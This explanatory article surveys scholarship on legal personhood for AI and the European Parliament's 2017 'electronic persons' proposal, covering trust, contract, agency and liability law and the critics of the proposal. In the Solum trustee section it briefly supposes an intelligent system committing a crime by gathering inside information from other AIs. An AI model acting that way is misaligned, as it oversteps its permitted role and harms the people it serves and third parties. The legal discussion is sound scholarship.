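# The academic debate on legal personhood for AI and the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution

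## The 2017 proposal and the question Solum asked in 1992

Legal personhood for artificial intelligence is the idea that some AI systems should hold rights or duties in their own name, as companies do. Legal scholars and philosophers have debated it since the early 1990s. The idea reached a wider public in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for the damage they cause. Some scholars would grant AI systems a few limited legal powers. Others think the status is unnecessary and harmful, and still others argue that the legal question can't be settled without asking what humans owe to machines.

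### What a legal person is

A legal person is any entity the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Humans are natural persons, and companies are juridical persons. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992), the starting point for much of the later debate, takes the idea from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who pointed out in 1909 that lawyers use "person" differently from everyone else. Asking whether something is a legal person means asking whether it can and should have some set of rights and duties. The set varies by kind of person but usually includes the right to own property and the capacity to sue and be sued.

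A company qualifies as a legal person because the arrangement is convenient, though it has no body and nobody needs to suppose that it has a mind. A supplier can make one contract with the company instead of hundreds with its shareholders, and can sue the company if it does not pay. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010), a review of the literature on personhood for machines, compares the status to a mask. It lets an entity act in law and answer for its acts, and it keeps the people behind the mask from being identified with the role. Because people can also use the status to hide fraud, states usually require companies to enter a public register and, in most cases, to have some minimum capital.

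The law has treated stranger things than companies as persons. Temples in Rome had legal rights, admiralty courts can find a ship "guilty", and in a twentieth-century Indian case an appellate court appointed a lawyer for a family idol in a dispute over its custody. Gray was uneasy about this and asked what the point was of placing a duty on a thing that cannot understand the law. Solum answers in a footnote that if a tree were liable for the damage its falling branch does, somebody would call the tree trimmer. A duty placed on a thing can influence the people around it. At least until robots care about losing money, an electronic person's duties would have to work in much the same way.

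### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, made the phrase "electronic persons" famous. The resolution was a request and changed no law. Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal, but it is up to the Commission to write one.

Members were worried about compensation. Under the rules of the time, a victim could recover if a manufacturer, operator, owner or user could have foreseen and avoided the robot's harmful behaviour. A victim could also sue the producer under the EU's product liability directive by proving damage, a defect and a causal link between them. But a robot that learns from its own experience might do harm that nobody foresaw, with no defect for the victim to prove. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias had named this problem the responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm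 and no human can fairly be held responsible under existing rules. Koops and colleagues report that in his 2007 dissertation he traced the gap to a loss of control, meaning that nobody controls such a machine's actions well enough to answer for them.

In paragraph 59 the European Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, on the model of car insurance;
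- a compensation fund with uses beyond paying for uninsured damage;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and regular payments;
- a public register in which a number would link each robot to its fund;
- a legal status of their own for robots "in the long run", under which the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, could become electronic persons and would have to pay for the damage they cause.

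The last of these is paragraph 59(f), which has drawn nearly all the controversy. It is weaker than the version in the draft that Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the file, presented on 31 May 2016. Paragraph 31(f) of that draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. The final text omits that phrase but keeps the duty to pay for damage. It also adds "in the long run" and says that electronic personality would only "possibly" apply to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties on their own.

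Parliament made other edits in the same direction. It removed Delvaux's statement that it was more and more urgent to address whether robots should have a legal status. It also removed a provision that would have let her compensation fund take in investments, donations and payments to robots for their services, which would in effect have given a robot an income. The largest change concerned the responsibility of other parties. In the draft, a robot's greater autonomy would have made them less responsible, although a long "education" would have made the robot's "teacher" more responsible. In paragraph 56 of the final text, greater autonomy makes the trainer more responsible. Members also added that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

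Parliament adopted this version by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary of *Civil law rules on robotics* in its legislative database. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) recounts that Delvaux said she had wanted to start a discussion about liability, not to present electronic personhood as the best solution. The French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans rejected the idea in a study that Parliament had commissioned, and the Commission never took up the idea.

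### Where the idea came from

Little is known about the proposal's academic sources. Delvaux named no legal scholar in the draft. In her explanatory statement, she wrote only that a working group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds". The legal affairs committee had decided in January 2015 to set up that group.

The idea was already in circulation. In *A legal analysis of human and electronic agents*, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner (2004) had proposed an "electronic person" for German law. They asked whose intention a contract expresses when a program negotiates and concludes it without the user ever seeing it. As Koops and colleagues explain, the pair found that none of the available analogies fit. A program cannot be a representative, because a representative must already be a legal subject. It does more than a messenger, because it shapes the terms. The rules for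 minors also fit badly, because minors contract for themselves and a program contracts for its user. Wettig and Zehendner therefore suggested a new kind of person, an agent with limited liability, together with a public register and liability funds. A trading partner could check the agent's solvency without tracing its owner, and the owner could cap the risk of using a program that is hard to control.

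Robotics researchers had the idea as well. euRobotics, a European coordination project, produced a suggestion for a green paper (a document meant to open a policy consultation) on legal issues in robotics, dated 31 December 2012, with a chapter on "electronic personhood". The AI and Robot Law Research Centre at the University of Würzburg reported in *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013) that it had helped to develop the proposals. Gunther, Loffler and colleagues had already used the term in the title of a conference paper, *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* (2012). The French technology lawyer Alain Bensoussan cited the green paper suggestion in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* (2015), where he argued that a robot is neither a human, an animal nor a mere thing, and needs its own legal category.

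A register, a fund and limited liability all reappear in paragraph 59. The overlap suggests borrowing, but these are ordinary tools of company and insurance law that anyone designing an artificial person might use. No document shows that Delvaux's group took them from Wettig and Zehendner or from euRobotics.

### Could a program be a trustee?

Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, wrote in 1992 that no existing program could justify a serious court case about personhood. He wanted instead to move a stalled philosophical debate forward. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that people ask whether a machine could pass for human in a typed conversation, rather than whether it can think. John Searle had answered with the Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching symbols and produces replies that convince Chinese readers, without understanding a word.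 Solum proposed asking what difference the dispute would make in court.

Solum's first case is a trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for a beneficiary on terms set by the settlor, the person who created the trust. At the first stage, a program does the routine work for many simple trusts. It places orders for shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program has followed the terms. At the second stage, programs invest better than people do, so settlors instruct their trustees to follow the program's advice. The human trustee, now nominally in charge of thousands of trusts, signs papers and steps in when somebody sues. At the third stage, a settlor leaves out the human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle. Solum asks whether the program itself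 could then be the trustee.

One objection is that a program cannot answer for its failures. A trustee who invests carelessly must make up the loss, and a program has no money. Solum replies that it could carry insurance, possibly at a lower premium than a human would pay. Insurance would cover negligence, but insurers may refuse to cover intentional wrongdoing such as theft, and nobody can jail a program. Whether this matters depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to deter, a program that cannot steal needs no deterring, which is if anything a reason to prefer it. If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public a lesson, it is hard to see what punishing software would mean. Solum notes that companies raise the same puzzle but are still subject to criminal law, and he leaves the question unresolved.

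Solum's reply about deterrence is limited because it assumes a program built to serve the trust. In a footnote, he concedes that a sufficiently intelligent system might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by gathering inside information from other AIs. His reply does not resolve the question of punishment for such a system.

The other objection is that a program might lack the judgement a trustee needs. Suppose the settlor told the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then the revolution came. A human would stop buying, but Solum imagines the program continuing because the bonds were cheap. Moral choices would also be difficult, since a trustee must be impartial between a beneficiary who needs more income now and another who will inherit the capital. In a lawsuit, the trustee must decide whether to settle and whether the lawyers are running up the bill.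 Careful drafting can remove some of these problems, but nobody can draft for every change of circumstance. Solum also found that trust law had no category of trustee limited to simple trusts, so a program would need to be able to run even the most complicated one.

In 2010, Koops and colleagues thought that much of this objection no longer held, because systems that adjust their own rules may cope with new circumstances, and a company, too, needs humans to act for it in court. They saw moral choice as the only real difficulty left.

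Solum responds by asking whether the law should create a limited-purpose trustee, a legal person that could administer simple trusts requiring little discretion. He thinks this could lower costs and reduce theft. But he would require somebody to be ready to take over, since a program that would leave the trust unmanaged at the first unexpected lawsuit should not be trustee. He does not think this makes the human in reserve the real trustee. If a settlor appoints a friend on the understanding that some lawyer will step in if trouble arises, and none does, nobody would say afterwards that the lawyer had been the trustee all along. Solum thereby introduced an idea that the later literature used a great deal, legal capacity limited to a particular task, which Samir Chopra and Laurence White defended at book length.

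### An AI that asks for its freedom

The second case is set much further in the future. An AI with the intellectual abilities of a human claims in court that nobody may own it, citing the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Solum asks whether an AI should have constitutional rights for its own sake. He therefore sets aside reasons based on benefits to humans, such as the useful things people might learn if AIs had free speech.

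Solum considers the objection that only natural persons can have constitutional rights. American companies have such rights, including free speech, but he does not rest his case on this because a company's rights may simply stand in for those of its shareholders. He argues instead that our concept of a person comes from a world in which every person we have met is human, and that it could change if we lived among machines with many human qualities. He answers the fear that AIs with rights might take over by saying that if they are dangerous, we should not build them. He admits that he does not know how to continue the conversation with somebody who holds that we protect humans simply because they are human, like us.

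A second group of objections holds that a machine might behave like a person but would still lack something essential. Solum considers six candidates: a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something), feelings, interests and free will. He rules out souls and interests as grounds for a legal decision because citizens of a plural society disagree too deeply about religion and the good life. He sees no special obstacle in free will, because he considers a human act free if conscious reasoning and deliberation cause it, and an AI's act could be free in the same sense.

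Solum explores the question of consciousness through an imagined trial. The AI testifies that it is conscious. Its owner's lawyer calls it a zombie that only acts as if it were aware, and the AI's lawyer replies that nobody can prove the other lawyer's neighbour is not a zombie either. Solum expects the jurors to be sceptical at first, since only brains have produced consciousness so far, and to decide in the end from their everyday experience with AIs. He recognises that the jurors could be wrong. A computer simulation of an earthquake is not an earthquake, and cognitive science might one day show that a convincing machine produces only the outward signs of consciousness. He says such knowledge would probably decide the matter against the machine, but he rejects Searle's confidence that we already know enough to rule machine consciousness out.

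The remaining objection is that AIs are property because people make them. John Locke held that each of us owns the product of our labour, and an AI is a product of labour. But parents, in a sense, make children and do not own them. Locke's explanation was that God makes children. Solum instead asks whether scientists who built an exact copy of a human being from raw materials would own it. Surely they would not. The fact that people make AIs therefore does not establish that AIs should be property. If AIs ought to be persons, they ought not to be property, so we must first decide whether they ought to be persons.

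In his closing parts, Solum insists that the two cases raise different questions. In the trustee case, the legal question should be whether an AI can do the job, and whether it has an inner life is "simply not a useful question". The Chinese Room is irrelevant here, because Searle never denied that a machine could pick shares well. But when an AI asks for rights for its own sake, its inner life matters a great deal. Solum gives no verdict on this second question. He thinks no available theory of personhood could settle it in advance, and that an answer has to wait until daily dealings with AIs make it urgent. The relevant evidence would then be the machines' behaviour and a well-confirmed account of what produces it. If AIs behaved in the right way, and the underlying processes turned out to be relatively similar to those of the human mind, we would have very good reason to treat them as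 persons.

Paragraph 59(f), as Parliament adopted it, fits Solum's trustee scenario. An electronic person whose only stated duty is to pay for damage needs money or insurance, and the victim has no reason to care whether it is conscious. Delvaux's draft was less clear. She never said whom the "specific rights" were meant to benefit, and she wanted a fund that could be used "in the interests of the robot".

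## The case for a limited legal status

Solum's trustee was a thought experiment, but by the mid-1990s companies were starting to let computers buy and sell for them. This created a practical problem for lawyers, because a program may agree to terms that its user never saw. The same problem later led Wettig and Zehendner to their electronic person. Most of the scholars who would give AI systems some legal standing began with this problem, or with the related question of who pays when such a program does harm, and most of them want much less than full personhood. Their proposals compete with a simpler rule that binds the user to whatever the program does, so each has to achieve something that this rule would not.

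### A contract that nobody read

Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, imagine a merchant who sells widgets through a computer. A buyer who has never dealt with the merchant asks for a price. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price with a formula it developed itself, accepts the buyer's order, sends the goods and takes the money. For a contract, English and American law require two parties who agree and intend to be bound. The buyer meets this requirement, but the merchant never learns of the sale, and the computer cannot be a party because it is not a legal person. The program also no longer reflects the merchant's intentions, since it has rewritten its own pricing rules.

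Allen and Widdison discuss four answers. One is to treat the computer as a tool, like a telephone, so that whatever it sends counts as coming from the merchant. An American court did roughly this in 1972, in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*. A driver whose insurance had lapsed killed a pedestrian, then asked the company to reinstate the policy retroactively. The company's agent warned it about the accident, but the clerks could not enter this in the computer, which sent the driver a notice of reinstatement. The court held the company to the notice and attributed the errors to its staff. Allen and Widdison think the tool rule is too harsh when the other side can see that something has gone wrong. Someone who pays a vending machine for one drink and gets two cannot claim that the seller has changed the offer.

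Courts could instead refuse to enforce deals made by autonomous computers. The validity of a sale would then depend on how the seller's software worked, which the buyer may have no way of knowing and no reason to care about. Or the law could make the computer a legal person, able to act as the merchant's agent. That would require a register to identify which computer is the person, because its hardware and software may be in several places. Allen and Widdison doubted that this was worth the expense, because traders willing to register a computer could just as well sign an agreement with each other about computer trading.

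Allen and Widdison took computer personhood seriously in 1996, but for the short term they preferred to bind the computer's user by relaxing contract law's requirement of intention. A merchant who makes a computer available for trading has a general intention to honour its deals, and courts could accept that as enough, much as they hold people to contracts they signed without reading. Allen and Widdison admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who signs an unread contract at least knows it exists. They based the rule mainly on reciprocity, arguing that a merchant who wants to benefit from other people's promises to the computer must also be bound by the computer's promises to them. They expected the pressure for personhood to grow as traders gave their computers more autonomy.

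### Programs as agents

Chopra and White (2004), in *Artificial Agents*, proposed taking the word "agent" literally. Agency law governs people who act for someone else, called the principal, as a clerk does when selling goods for a shop. If the shop has told the clerk to make certain deals, the clerk has actual authority, and those deals bind the shop as if its owner had made them. If the shop has only led customers to believe that the clerk may make a deal, the clerk has apparent authority, and the shop must honour that deal too, but it can refuse any deal covered by neither kind of authority.

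A program would have actual authority to make the contracts that its user has permitted and equipped it to make. Suppose a company lets a program order up to £5,000 of paper at a time, and the program orders £50,000 worth. If the supplier knew about the limit, the company could refuse to pay for the order. If the company had already paid for several orders of that size without complaint, the supplier could rely on the program's apparent authority, and the company would have to pay. Under a strict tool rule, the company would have to pay in both cases.

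Chopra and White compare the possible solutions by asking who bears the loss when a program behaves erratically. Two of the solutions adapt ordinary contract law. In one, the user makes a standing offer to the whole world to honour the program's deals. In the other, a court asks what the other party could reasonably think the user intended.

| How the law treats the program | Must the user honour an erratic deal? | What else can the parties do? |
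|---|---|---|
| As a tool | Yes, unless courts add a test of reasonableness | The user may recover the loss from the program's designer |
| As the means of a standing offer, or as a sign of the user's intention | Generally no, if the other party could not reasonably think the user would agree | |
| As an agent without personhood | No, if the deal is outside the program's actual and apparent authority | The other party cannot sue the program but may have a claim against its designer |
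| As an agent and a legal person | No, if the deal is outside the program's authority | The other party can sue the program, which might in turn sue its designer |

For erratic deals, the second and third rows give nearly the same result. A rule that binds the user to every deal the other party could reasonably rely on achieves most of what agency law would, without giving the program any status. But agency law has many settled answers about authority, and it also covers knowledge. If a customer tells a shop's clerk about a dangerous defect, the law will often treat the shop as knowing about it. Chopra and White wanted a similar rule for information that programs acquire, which a rule about contracts alone would not provide.

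An obvious objection to treating software as an agent is that American law usually defines an agent as a person. Chopra and White reply that Roman slaves could make contracts for their masters even though they were not legal persons. They concede that another requirement, that an agent be of sound mind and understand what it is doing, would need adapting for software.

Personhood would add only the right to sue the program for exceeding its authority. Chopra and White think that people rarely rely on this right against human agents, so its absence would matter little. The right would also be useless unless the program had money. When many copies of one program work together, it is also hard to say whether they would be one person or many. In 2004, Chopra and White concluded that contracts were not a sufficient reason to make programs legal persons.

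The publisher of Chopra and White's 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes it as arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent, and most contributors to a 2012 online symposium went straight to its chapter on that subject. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, protested that the book did not advocate personhood. It proposed that the law first treat programs as agents, and consider personhood later if they came to play a rich enough role in social and economic life. He thought the law might already justify making them persons for the purpose of contracting, but that agency without personhood would give the same results.

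Chopra and White's book distinguishes between dependent legal persons, such as companies and small children, who need somebody else to act for them, and independent ones, who can act for themselves. It concludes that software could in principle become either. Chopra and White regard personhood as a decision for the law, because legal systems have never granted it by checking for a particular inner property. English law denied married women a separate legal personality for most purposes until the nineteenth century, though nobody doubted that they were conscious. It also allows claimants to sue a ship. In a passage from the book's conclusion, which Chopra reprinted in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)* (2013), the relevant questions are practical ones, including whether a program can control money, whether it would need insurance, what lawsuits against it would cost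 and whether existing doctrines already explain its dealings. Chopra and White expected legislatures to settle the matter, perhaps by setting up a "Turing register" of recognised agents.

The history supports Chopra and White's view of what the law can do. It gives weaker support to their book's closing claim that, in a society where programs hold a lot of executive power, continuing to deny them personhood would achieve nothing. By Chopra and White's own method, someone would have to show what granting personhood would achieve.

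Scholars have since returned to agency law because companies now sell AI agents that browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to identify the problems these systems raise. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also use agency law to identify likely problems, then ask how computer science could solve them. Agency law can help identify problems in this way whether or not an AI system is legally anyone's agent.

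### Software as an actant

Allen and Widdison borrowed from the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner when they suggested that commercial habit might one day turn computers into persons. Writing about companies in the 1980s, Teubner held that it makes sense for the law to treat an organisation as a person once people deal with it as a single actor. His lecture *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007), based on the same ideas as his article of the previous year, applies this reasoning to animals and software too.

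Teubner starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described an organisation as a chain of messages rather than a group of people. The organisation becomes an actor when the messages include a description of the organisation itself and people treat some of them as its decisions. On this view, an actor needs other people to attribute actions to it, but it does not need a mind or a soul. Luhmann counted only humans and organisations as actors, and Teubner sees no good reason to stop there. He takes up the word "actant" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who used it for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action. A program that sets prices and answers offers is an actant.

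Teubner thinks that people personify things to cope with uncertainty. Somebody haggling with a pricing program cannot work out from its code what it will do, so they treat it as a black box and learn about it only from how it responds to their offers. They assume that they can send the program a message and expect a reply. They also assume that each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, which sociologists call double contingency. These assumptions don't make the program predictable, but they let the person negotiate with it.

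This explains well why people treat software as a person, but it doesn't show that the law should, since people also talk to their cars. Teubner's own theory allows for this distinction. He argues against Latour that new actors do not join a single community with one set of properties, and that their nature varies greatly between social settings. Software could therefore count as an actor in a market without having any standing in politics.

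In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), Teubner applies this to liability and distinguishes three risks. The autonomy risk comes from decisions a program makes on its own. The association risk arises when a human and a program work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The network risk arises when many computer systems interact. Teubner rejects full legal personhood as a response to any of these risks and wants the law to give software a status that matches its role. A program that buys things for its user needs the power to bind that user, but it doesn't need to own property or hold claims. In a network, there may be no single program that a court could identify as the person.

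German law already has such a reduced status, called partial legal capacity, which lets an entity hold some legal powers or duties without being a full legal person. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, gives the example of an unborn child, who can inherit under the German Civil Code and has a claim if somebody damages its health before birth. German courts have also recognised the partial legal capacity of associations of flat owners. Gruber concludes that legal capacity comes in many forms and degrees, and that lawmakers can add new ones. He also notes that the concept had not yet played a significant part in information technology law.

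Teubner and Anna Beckers set out a separate liability rule for each risk in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For the autonomy risk, they propose vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. A court would treat the program as the user's helper and make the user pay if the program had acted wrongly. For the association risk, they treat the human and the machine as a joint enterprise and place liability on the business behind it, so a victim need not prove whether the human or the machine made the mistake. For the network risk, they want an industry fund to pay, because no individual wrongdoer can be found.

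The vicarious liability proposal also makes the user liable. It improves on ordinary negligence law, under which a careful user might owe nothing. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would protect victims at least as well and would spare courts from deciding what counts as wrongdoing by a program. Teubner and Beckers' version is fairer to users, however, because they would not have to pay when the program did nothing wrong. In the network case, a rule making the user liable fails because nobody can say whose program caused the harm. But the remedy there is a fund, which can pay victims without any program having legal capacity.

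Courts have also achieved much without creating new legal subjects. Gruber describes a 2009 German case in which a man's wife used his eBay account to offer a "Cartier style" necklace. He had kept his login details in a desk that she could open. The Federal Court of Justice held that he was liable as if he had acted himself, because careless handling of an account leaves other people unable to tell who is trading. The court could protect them without giving the account legal status.

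### A fund without a person

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, published two articles on these questions in 2018, *Vital, Sophia, and Co* and *Apples, oranges, robots*. He complains that the debate confuses two kinds of legal status. A legal person has rights and duties of its own, which for humans include constitutional rights. An accountable agent can create rights and obligations in contract and business law, usually for somebody else. Pagallo thinks either status can exist without the other. The European Union acted as an agent for almost two decades before it had legal personality, and a small child has rights as a person long before it can be an accountable agent.

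The two kinds of status also need different justifications. The law recognises humans as persons because of their dignity, their consciousness and their capacity to suffer, and Pagallo sees none of these in current robots. Whether a robot should be an accountable agent depends on whether the arrangement makes business more efficient and leaves somebody able to pay. In 2014, for example, a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed a program called Vital to its board because it was good at spotting investments in treatments for age-related disease. Pagallo thinks this role may make some sense, but he compares Saudi Arabia's decision to make the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in October 2017 to the Emperor Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator.

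Pagallo's main example of accountability without personhood is the digital peculium. In Rome, a peculium was money or property that the head of a household let a slave or a son manage. The slave could trade with it, but it still belonged to the master. A creditor sued the master, who ordinarily owed no more than the peculium was worth. A slave's bad bargain therefore could not ruin the master, and people who traded with the slave had a fund to claim against. In a digital version, the owner of a trading program would set aside a fund for the program's dealings, and the other party could check its size before agreeing to a deal. Pagallo also suggests a peculium for fleets of shared self-driving cars. Italy, like many other countries, has a public fund for victims of road accidents, and a peculium built into the design of the cars could serve a similar purpose.

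A peculium limits the owner's losses to the fund, which may encourage people to use programs they cannot fully predict. The arrangement is reasonably fair to a trading partner who has checked the fund and agreed to the risk. But a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car has not agreed to the risk, and does worse than under unlimited liability whenever the damage exceeds the fund. The proposal is therefore much stronger for contracts than for accidents, unless the law sets a high minimum for the fund or also requires insurance. Critics of electronic persons make a similar complaint about liability shields. Pagallo treats this as a practical matter of designing the fund and the register properly.

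Pagallo finds the resolution ambiguous about whether "electronic persons" would be full legal persons, accountable agents in business law, or both. He recommends that lawmakers drop full personhood for the medium term, take new forms of accountability seriously and test them in practice. His model for the testing is Japan, which has set up special zones where companies and officials can try out robots and the rules for them. One opened in Tsukuba in 2011.

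Some of this disagreement is over what "legal person" means. On the broad definition that Solum took from Gray, a robot that owed debts in its own name would be a legal person. Pagallo reserves the term for a fuller status. The electronic person's one stated duty, to make good any damage it causes, is close to what he calls accountability. But his peculium does not require the robot to have even that duty, because the fund can remain the owner's property, as it did in Rome. Parliament could therefore have provided for such a fund by combining two of its other options, limited liability and the register.

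### Defences of the electronic person

A few scholars defend something like the electronic person on practical grounds. In 2010, Koops and colleagues proposed a three-stage plan. Courts would first stretch existing law to cover new cases. In the middle term, legislatures could give some machines limited personhood combined with strict liability. Full personhood, with what they call "posthuman" rights, would come up only in the long term. The middle stage is close to what Parliament asked the Commission to study in 2017. In Germany, Linardatos (2021), in *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*, examines how private law should attribute the acts of autonomous and connected systems, including whether an "ePerson" could channel liability to the machine.

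*AI and Legal Personality in Private Law*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law* (2023), argues that people often dismiss Parliament's idea without serious consideration. A common objection is that AI systems are too unlike humans or lack the necessary capacities. The article answers that legislators can confer personality on whatever they like. They can also choose which rights and duties come with it, so an AI system need not receive those of a human or a company. The article argues that legal personality could help victims by closing the responsibility gap and easing the burden of proof. It concludes that personality may not be a panacea but is worth considering.

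Suppose a delivery robot knocks somebody down. One firm built it, another updates its software and a third runs it. If the robot were an electronic person with strict liability, the victim could make one claim against it and would have to prove only the damage and its cause. The three firms could argue later about who should refill the fund that paid the claim. This would be easier for the victim than finding out which firm was at fault. But strict liability for the firm that runs the robot would also give the victim one defendant and the same light burden of proof, and that firm could then recover money from the other two.

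The electronic person has a clearer advantage if the firm running the robot goes bankrupt. All the firm's creditors can claim money that belongs to the firm, as the peculium managed by a Roman slave belonged to the master, so the victim might get only a small share. If the money belonged to the robot, the firm's other creditors could not claim it. An insurance policy that pays the victim directly would have the same effect.

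## The case against electronic persons

Before Parliament voted, Nathalie Nevejans of the Université d'Artois had told it that insurance could serve the same purpose as an electronic person. She made the argument in a study of Delvaux's draft, which she finished for the legal affairs committee in October 2016.

### A human behind the robot, or nobody

Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, pointed out that the draft made no claim about robots' minds. People who want legal personality for animals, by contrast, usually argue that animals can suffer. Delvaux wanted robots to be persons only so that they could be liable, which made the company the natural model. But Nevejans argued that a company can act in law only because humans represent it. If a human also represents the robot, the new status is an elaborate and pointless fiction. If nobody does, the robot would have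 to act in law by itself, which a machine without consciousness or a will cannot do.

The first half of the dilemma would apply equally to companies. Humans stand behind every company, yet companies are useful, partly because they keep the business's money separate from the owners'. An electronic person with its own fund would do the same, for better or worse. The second half is harder to answer. The law provides representatives for those who cannot act for themselves, such as a guardian for a small child or the lawyer whom the Indian court appointed for the idol. But somebody would have to choose and pay the robot's representative, so there would again be a human behind the robot.

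Nevejans also expected the status to bring unwanted rights. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person, and why anyone would buy such a machine. These were fair questions about the draft, but Parliament dropped the passages that prompted them. An electronic person that only has to pay for damage has no more claim to annual leave than a company. Nevejans also worried that calling a machine a person would blur the line between humans and machines and lower the standing of humans, an objection that no rewording could have met.

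Her practical objection also remained after the edits. If the aim is to compensate victims, she wrote, compulsory insurance would do it far better than electronic personhood, perhaps with a compensation fund for the cases it missed. Delvaux's list already included both. She wanted humans to bear the underlying liability: the designer or producer for a faulty algorithm, the user or owner for harm done in use or while the robot was still learning, and the programmer of an application on an open-source robot for harm that application caused. She admitted that it may be difficult to find out why a self-learning robot did harm, and that deciding who was ultimately responsible would remain tricky. If an insurer had to pay first, the victim would not have to settle these questions to be compensated.

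### The open letter of 2018

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting a strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. She wrote an open letter to the Commission, and the technology trade show SIDO Lyon (2018) published her call for signatures. That April, *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. Among them were Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), written by one of the signatories, reported that the number had reached 257 by 8 June.

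The signatories denied that self-learning robots make liability impossible to prove. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they blamed this belief on an exaggerated idea of what robots can do and a picture of them "distorted by Science-Fiction". They also rejected three models for the new status. They thought modelling it on a natural person would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, because robots would then hold human rights such as dignity and citizenship. A robot modelled on a company would need humans to direct and represent it, and a trust would still need a human trustee. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes them as saying the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

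The human rights argument is the weakest of these. James Hughes, a sociologist who agreed that the robots of the day had no moral standing, told Gizmodo that it was circular because it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant only that a robot's rights might conflict with people's, that is true of all rights. Parliament had not proposed the natural-person model, as Delvaux said in a press release on 13 April (Hansens, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). She complained that the signatories had read only part of her report, and said she preferred to place liability on whoever was best able to prevent the risk, an approach that the resolution mentions in paragraph 53.

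The technical argument was about the robots of 2018, and it weakens as machines do more on their own. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the open letter, gave Gizmodo an argument that doesn't depend on what robots can do. She said that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, but nobody holds it legally responsible. The law can hold a person responsible for something unpredictable without treating that thing as a person.

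Pagallo objected that the three models are not the only options. Scholars had also proposed registers, insurance and the digital peculium. This is a good argument that the letter did not rule out every legal status for machines, but it gives little support to electronic personhood, since none of these devices requires a robot to be a person.

Some signatories suspected that the proposal was meant to protect industry. Nevejans told Delcker that it would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Sharkey called it a "slimy way" for them to escape that responsibility. Delcker found that some manufacturers supported the idea. But their support is weak evidence of Parliament's motives, and the final text had made a robot's trainer more responsible.

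The signatory who wrote for RENFORCE Blog had more modest reasons. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, Sybe de Vries had questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status. The EU can harmonise national laws where the internal market needs it, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to justify on that ground. It was also unclear which robots "make autonomous decisions", since the same could be said of the Game of Life, a computer simulation that follows a few simple rules. The signatory concluded that Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after more study. This conclusion does not rule out that electronic persons might one day be useful.

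### A debtor that nobody can reach

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a more careful case. They agree with the defenders of a limited status that legal personality is a useful fiction and that it is divisible, so an entity can have some legal rights without having others. For example, the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations could bring a claim against a state, but added that this did not make the UN a state or give it the same rights as one.

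Bryson, Diamantis and Grant therefore argued that lawmakers should ask whether giving robots a particular right or duty would serve the purposes of the legal system. They said the law should further the material interests of the persons it already recognises and enforce sufficiently weighty moral rights, giving priority to humans when rights are equally weighty. They found no moral interest that required personhood for robots. There was no wide agreement that any existing robot had moral rights, and if engineers became able to build one that did, they could choose not to. The remaining consideration was the harm that robot personhood could do to everyone else.

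Those problems arise because a legal person can have a duty without being made to perform it. The UN has been able to bring claims since the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion in the late 1940s. It took another half century to confirm that the UN must also answer for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. Similarly, an electronic person might be able to enforce its rights against humans who had no practical way to enforce theirs against it.

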